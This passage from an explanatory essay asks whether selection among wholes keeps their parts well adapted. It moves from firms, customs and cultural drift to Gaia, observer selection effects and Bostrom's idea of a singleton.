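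Competition could also discourage testing. Shulman warns that if a small gain in productivity lets one superorganism outgrow its rivals, all of them may have to adopt changes that increase the risk of insanity or altered values. In the example, a rival that saved a new state every month but skipped the tests would lose less than 2% of its copies' time, compared with 15% for the superorganism that ran the tests.

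## Does the argument hold for firms, cultures and humanity as a whole?

Firms already compete much as Shulman expected superorganisms of emulated minds to compete. Profitable firms expand, and firms that keep losing money close. Cultures disappear much more rarely, and humanity has no rival that could replace it. If parts serve a whole well only because of selection among wholes, we should expect people to serve their firms better than their cultures, and their cultures better than humanity.

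### Firms

Alchian (1950) argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that competition can select good business practices even if nobody understands why they are good. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its owner's reasoning. It doesn't need to maximize profit, because it only has to do better than its actual competitors.

Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on the other roads soon run out of fuel, and an onlooker might think the ones still moving had planned well. If the petrol were moved to another road, traffic would resume there instead, although no driver had changed course.

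Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. In an example that Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left their places to their heirs, around ten would still be playing after a thousand years. A very old firm could also have survived by luck, if enough firms started out.

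Real owners do plan, and they copy successful firms, often without knowing which practices led to the success. Some copy badly and accidentally do something better. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Alchian thought that change makes it almost impossible for a single firm to find the best practice by trial and error. If profits rise after a firm raises its prices, but demand was changing at the same time, the owner can't tell whether the new prices helped. The economy as a whole can still adapt, as long as some firms happen to suit the new conditions. But in Alchian's analogy, drivers who run out of petrol can set off again when it reaches their road, whereas a bankrupt firm no longer exists. The longer only one practice has been profitable, the fewer firms are left that do anything else.

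In 1953 Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian. According to *Special Issue Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on evolution and business strategy, Friedman used selection to justify the assumption that firms maximise their returns, while Alchian claimed only that relatively good firms outlast worse ones. Sidney Winter examined Friedman's reasoning in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). For selection to work as Friedman described, a firm that does well has to keep the practices that made it successful and use its profits to expand. Otherwise its success doesn't make those practices more common.

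Winter and Richard Nelson applied this to changing conditions in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. As in step 4 of the argument, they argued that competition tests a firm's routines thoroughly only under conditions that last a long time, so there is no reason to expect the surviving routines to suit conditions that firms have not met repeatedly.

Suppose a practice lets firms grow 10% a year faster than their competitors, and the firms that use it start with 1% of the market. They need about 48 years to reach half of the market. If the conditions that favour the practice last only 15 years, these firms reach about 4%. Other firms can copy the practice, which spreads it faster, but they may finish copying it just as it stops being useful.

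American mortgage lending before 2007 seems to have gone wrong partly for this reason. House prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the 1930s, so lenders relied on methods untested by such a fall. For years, lenders that took the risk grew faster than cautious ones, just as plants without frost-proof seeds outgrow those with them in years without frost. Conflicting interests also contributed, because many brokers earned a commission on each loan and lost nothing if the borrower stopped paying.

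### Customs

In a culture, the parts are people, and customs guide much of what they do. A custom can be useful without anyone knowing why. People in Mexico and Central America have long cooked maize with lime or wood ash, which releases the vitamin niacin so the body can absorb it. Europeans took maize home without this custom. Where poor people lived mainly on maize, first in southern Europe and later in the southern United States, many developed pellagra, a deadly disease caused by a lack of niacin.

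Customs vary because people experiment and make mistakes when they copy each other. They spread when people copy their parents, their neighbours or people they admire, and die out when nobody copies them. A custom can also disappear along with the group that practised it. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out. About 2% to 31% did so per generation, depending on the region, often because the survivors of a defeat scattered and joined other groups. The researchers calculated that at these rates, a custom that helps groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread as groups that have it replace groups that lack it.

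A culture that faces faster change than this depends on its members to drop old customs and copy better ones. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying helps a population less than one might expect. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit of 1, and working it out for oneself reduces that benefit by 0.3. Copying a random member of the previous generation avoids this reduction, but the copied behaviour may be out of date, because every old behaviour becomes wrong each time the environment changes.

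While copiers are rare, they do well, because nearly everyone they copy has worked out the right behaviour. As they become more common, they increasingly copy one another, and outdated behaviour lasts longer. Copying spreads until copiers are right only 70% of the time, because at that point both strategies earn 0.7 on average. If the environment changes with probability *u* in each generation, the share of copiers settles at

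(0.3 − *u*) / (0.3 × (1 − *u*))

| Chance of change per generation | Share of copiers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 30% or more | 0 |

Everyone earns 0.7 on average in every row, so the population would do just as well if nobody copied. Natural selection can therefore favour copying that doesn't benefit the population.

Boyd and Richerson replied in 1995 that copying does benefit a population if it makes people's own learning easier or more accurate. For example, people might try what they have copied and learn for themselves only if it fails. If everyone did this and the environment changed in 10% of generations, the average payoff in the example would be 0.97. But this works only if people notice that the old behaviour has failed. If an outdated custom does its harm thirty years later, they will probably have taught it to their children by then.

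### An experiment with 4,800 people

Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, tested how people copy when the environment changes. They ran 180 computer simulations, each following a population of 40 agents for 40 generations. A human participant made each agent's decision. The environment was either "blue" or "yellow" and switched every ten generations, and an agent did well if its participant named the current colour.

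Some participants looked for one second at 80 dots, of which 52 were always the environment's colour. In pilot tests, people judged such displays correctly more than 95% of the time. Other participants, the copiers, saw only what earlier participants had decided. A simulated agent's gene determined whether its participant saw the dots or the earlier decisions. An agent gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 0.3 if its participant looked at the dots, and agents with more points were more likely to have offspring. The gene for copying could therefore spread as long as earlier decisions were a good guide.

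The copiers had different information in each of the five conditions. In two of these, they could also pay to look at the dots. The accuracy figures in the table are for copiers who didn't look.

| What copiers saw | Accuracy just after a switch | Accuracy nine generations later | Fall in the share of copiers after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision from the last generation | 29% | 70% | 16 points |
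| All decisions from the last generation | 11% | 90% | 46 points |
| All decisions from the last three generations | 11% | 89% | 46 points |
| Last generation, with the option to look | 19% | 93% | 34 points |
| Last three generations, with the option to look | 21% | 93% | 36 points |

While the environment was stable, copiers who saw many decisions did much better than those who saw only one, but they did much worse just after it switched, because most of them followed the majority. Copiers who saw three generations of decisions also took longer to recover. They gave the oldest generation's decisions almost as much weight as the latest ones.

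Participants who saw many decisions knew that the environment could change, and some noticed when it did. Among those who saw only the last generation's decisions, a typical copier's chance of paying to look at the dots rose from about 1% to 15% one generation after a switch, when the majority had begun to shrink. Many of those who saw three generations of decisions noticed that the minority was growing and joined it. About 5% of participants went against the majority more often than not. They were usually wrong, but they kept the other answer in circulation, so others could still copy it after a switch.

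The experiment offered only two colours, which made recovery easier because anyone who rejected an outdated answer automatically chose the right one. But copiers couldn't see which earlier participants had succeeded, and this made recovery harder. Morgan and colleagues think such information could have helped, though in real life it is often unclear or arrives late. The results show how quickly individuals abandon an outdated custom, but they don't test selection among cultures, because the populations didn't compete with one another.

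Traditions have a similar weakness. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn 2022) argues that following tradition can be a good strategy over the long run, even though it leaves people with unsuitable customs when the world changes. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) found that people whose ancestors lived with more variable climates value tradition less today. This fits Rogers's model, in which fewer people copy others when change is faster, although other differences between the populations could also explain it.

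### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks selection among cultures has become too weak to keep their customs useful. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car that will leave the road if it goes too fast for the driver to react. He worries about norms that are hard for one person to change because everyone else enforces them, such as those about marriage, schooling and work. He isn't worried about technology or business methods, which one person or firm can change alone and which he thinks are improving faster than ever.

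Hanson says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed the ones whose customs served them badly, and neighbours took their place. Conditions changed slowly, since the world's population took about a thousand years to double. Today an elite with similar norms sets the standard almost everywhere, cultures rarely die, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Activists also change norms on purpose, mostly for reasons he thinks have little to do with whether a culture will last.

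All of these changes would make it harder for selection to keep up. In the moving-optimum model, if variety among cultures fell to a tenth of its former level and selection stayed equally strong, the fastest change they could keep up with would also fall to a tenth.

Hanson's main evidence is fertility. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, and fertility in more than half of all countries is now too low to keep the population steady without immigration. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Meanwhile, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) have been doubling about every twenty years. At that pace, the roughly 400,000 Amish would outnumber the world's present population in a little under 300 years.

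Low fertility reduces a culture's chances of lasting, but drifting norms may not be the cause. Contraception has separated sex from having children, so a desire that used to produce large families no longer does. In countries with very different norms, fewer children die and each one costs more to raise. People may also have good reasons to prefer small families. Hanson suggests that drift may also have contributed to mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but these have many other possible causes.

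It is also unclear how uniform the world has become. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. This counts against the idea of a single world culture, but it doesn't refute Hanson, since elites could be converging while whole populations diverge.

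### Replies to Hanson

After Hanson's 2024 talk on cultural drift, a listener asked in the post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace societies that have too few children, selection among cultures is working as it should. Hanson himself says humanity would not die out. The losses he fears, such as reduced innovation and less liberal norms, are losses by the standards of present-day culture.

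The listener is right that replacement would be a form of selection, but a slow one. Hanson also expects the successors to become rich and peaceful, form a new world culture and start drifting too. If he is right, replacement would not solve the problem for long.

The essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who had interviewed Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that civilisation will collapse. Hanson's forecast depends partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas, and Jones warned that his results were not a forecast. The essay quotes an interview in which Boyd said that scientific institutions have made progress depend less on population size. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but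 he doubts that it will arrive in time. The essay considers that doubt too pessimistic, but adds that AI wouldn't stop norms from drifting and might make the problem worse.

The essay is more pessimistic about remedies. A government could pay people to form communities with unusual norms, but the children would probably join the surrounding culture unless the community was very insular, and most people would object to their government funding cults. Hanson thinks dividing the world into many separate cultures would help but would greatly reduce innovation. The paper *Paradox of diversity* describes a related trade-off, in which a more varied society has more ideas to combine but more trouble communicating and coordinating.

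Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, present a theory in which variety is a cause of adaptive capacity. When people migrate or their economy is transformed, their inherited customs may no longer suit their surroundings. In this theory, customs then change as parents pass on better-adapted versions, people copy their contemporaries, and those with well-suited customs leave more descendants. According to the theory, differences in variety among prehistoric populations led to differences in their capacity to adapt, which helped their cultures diverge.

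The theory predicts that peoples will differ more in culture if their ancestors' environments differed more. It also predicts that the descendants of more varied prehistoric populations will still be more varied today, even after adapting to a shared environment. Galor and colleagues report support for these predictions in folklore, music, pictures of common concepts, and surveys of norms and values. In *Roots of Cultural Diversity*, they had already found less cultural diversity in societies whose ancestors migrated farther from Africa. This may be because each group that left to settle new land took only part of its parent group's variety.

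These findings measure how varied societies are and how much they differ from one another, but not how well varied and uniform societies coped with the same sudden change. That comparison is needed to support Hanson's argument. Distance from Africa may also correlate with other influences, such as climate and how long ago people settled a region.

### A whole with no rivals

There is only one humanity, so selection has no variation between humanities to act on. By Williams's rule, people can't have evolved to serve humanity. Humanity can still benefit from by-products, as when a country develops a vaccine for its own citizens and other countries then use it.

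In 2023 Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry argued that this makes the global environment harder to protect. On their account, thousands of years of competition between human groups favoured larger groups that took more from their surroundings. Some groups also developed rules to protect the resources they depended on, usually after doing some damage and within a single society that could enforce the rules. For example, a village might limit tree cutting after a neighbouring village has lost its forest.

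A stable climate needs rules that cover everybody, but competition between nations still rewards the use of cheap fuel, and people have no other Earth whose mistakes they could learn from. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry conclude that cultural evolution as it has worked so far will tend to obstruct global solutions, and that people will have to change how it works.

People have sometimes cooperated globally without any such selection. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to limit the gases, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Chemists understood the danger, so governments didn't need the experience of other planets to act. Fossil fuels are a much harder case, because only a few companies made the ozone-destroying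 gases and they could develop substitutes fairly quickly.

### Are human societies like organisms?

Even nations, which do have rivals, may not be wholes in the way that bodies and bee colonies are. The biologist Daniel McShea gives grounds for doubt in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023).

A cell belongs to one body, but a person may belong to a family, a workplace, a tennis club and a religion, each with different members. Selection can't easily act on a society without a clear boundary. McShea also points out that most societies seldom produce daughter societies, and compete mainly by growing or lasting longer. When societies reproduce, selection can act on many variants at once and combine the best ones. A society that only grows or persists can try few changes at a time, so complex adaptations would build up very slowly.

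People in societies also differ from the parts of organisms. They can change roles, as when a firefighter becomes a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Parts of well-integrated wholes also tend to lose abilities they no longer need. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have lost most of the genes of their bacterial ancestors, and the workers of some social insects have no ovaries. Humans have lost nothing comparable, and a person can survive alone in the wild.

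McShea calls his judgements impressionistic because nobody has collected the data needed to compare human societies with other wholes in these respects. He also says human societies may have become integrated by a different route. But if his judgements are right, people never served their societies as reliably as cells serve bodies, so rapid change has less to disrupt.

The loose structure of societies can also protect people when a society fails. Someone who can learn a new trade and move to another country may survive the collapse of their own, while a liver cell dies with its body. But moving would not help if civilisation collapsed everywhere.

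### Gaia

Biologists have debated for decades whether a whole without rivals can become well organised. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that living things together keep the Earth fit for life, for example by regulating its temperature. Lovelock called this system Gaia.

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced life that regulates its planet. Selection would have required many planets where life had failed to do this and had died out, and the successful planets would have had to reproduce. He also argued that plants making oxygen for the good of the planet would lose out to mutants that put no resources into making it.

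In 1983, Lovelock and Andrew Watson responded with a computer model called Daisyworld. Its planet has black daisies, which absorb sunlight, and white ones, which reflect it. Both grow best at the same temperature. When the sun is weak, black daisies stay warmer and spread, which heats the planet. As the sun grows brighter, white daisies gain the advantage and cool the planet as they spread. The temperature stays fairly steady over a wide range of sunlight, without any competition between planets.

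Like the Sudoku-solving community of species, Daisyworld works only because what helps a part also helps the whole. If a daisy's colour had opposite effects on its own temperature and the planet's, the same competition would make the planet's temperature less stable.

The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle criticised the Gaia hypothesis in 1981 on much the same grounds as Dawkins, but in 2014 he proposed that selection might work through survival alone. If systems differ in stability, the less stable ones disappear first, even if none reproduces. A system that lasts longer also has more time to acquire features that help it last.

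In 2018 Timothy Lenton and colleagues described how something similar could happen on a single planet. Some combinations of life and environment destroy the conditions they depend on and soon give way to others, while stable combinations persist. Suppose a planet switches between two kinds of state, one that lasts a billion years on average and one that lasts 10 million. It will spend about 99% of its time in the long-lasting kind, even if it has no other planets to compete with.

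Whether this process counts as natural selection depends partly on how broadly one defines the term. The process can explain why an old system is stable, but it gives the system no way to copy a successful feature and improve on it in many places at once. It also works on a single planet only if something survives each failure. Humanity can learn this way from a famine or a badly designed government, but not from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

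### A record that only survivors can read

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) against taking humanity's survival so far as evidence that it handles new dangers well. If our ancestors had died out, nobody would be here to look back, so anyone who does look back will find a record of survival. *Observer selection effects* makes the same point about evolution. About 99.9% of all species have died out, yet every person alive has an unbroken line of ancestors that came through at least five mass extinctions.

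Suppose 1,000 dangerous planets and 1,000 safe ones each have one civilisation. Its chance of dying out each century is 10% on a dangerous planet and 0.1% on a safe one. After 5,000 years, about five civilisations remain on the dangerous planets and about 950 on the safe ones. Historians in all the surviving civilisations would write that theirs had survived for 5,000 years, but those on the dangerous planets would be wrong to feel safe.

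The same filter affects evidence about natural disasters. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2010 article, summarised in *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, that people may underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing, because such events can't appear in their recent past. In 2024 the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputed that this biases estimates of risk. The planet example gives his view some support, because nearly all the surviving historians live on safe planets. If both kinds of planet were equally common at the start, a historian who didn't know which kind they lived on could reasonably bet on a safe one.

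Some evidence avoids the filter. Shulman and Bostrom examined how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence, to judge whether engineers could do the same. They considered traits that had evolved more than once. Octopuses, for example, became clever independently of our ancestors, and we would presumably be here even if they hadn't.

Even a fair estimate of past risks may not apply to new ones. Civilisation is more than 5,000 years old but has had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years.

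### A singleton

Bostrom also worried about what selection might favour in the future. If minds could copy themselves and compete freely, those that worked without rest might displace those that spent time on play, friendship or art. The most productive minds might not even be conscious. People could lose most of what they value without any catastrophe, because those things made them less competitive.

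He argued that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. A singleton is his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to stop anyone from challenging it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. A singleton could use taxes, subsidies and bans to make valued ways of life succeed. A country that did this alone would risk losing out to less scrupulous rivals.

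A singleton would thus steer evolution by understanding, and it would have to understand a great deal. No rival could replace it if it made a serious mistake. Bostrom acknowledged in a later essay, *What is a Singleton?*, that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. The people who run it might also compete for power at everyone else's expense, which would be a conflict failure.

A singleton could recover some of the benefits of selection by letting regions try different policies and copying the ones that worked. This could improve schools or hospitals, where one region's mistakes do limited harm. It would help much less with a danger that threatens every region at once, such as an engineered virus that spreads worldwide before anyone notices.
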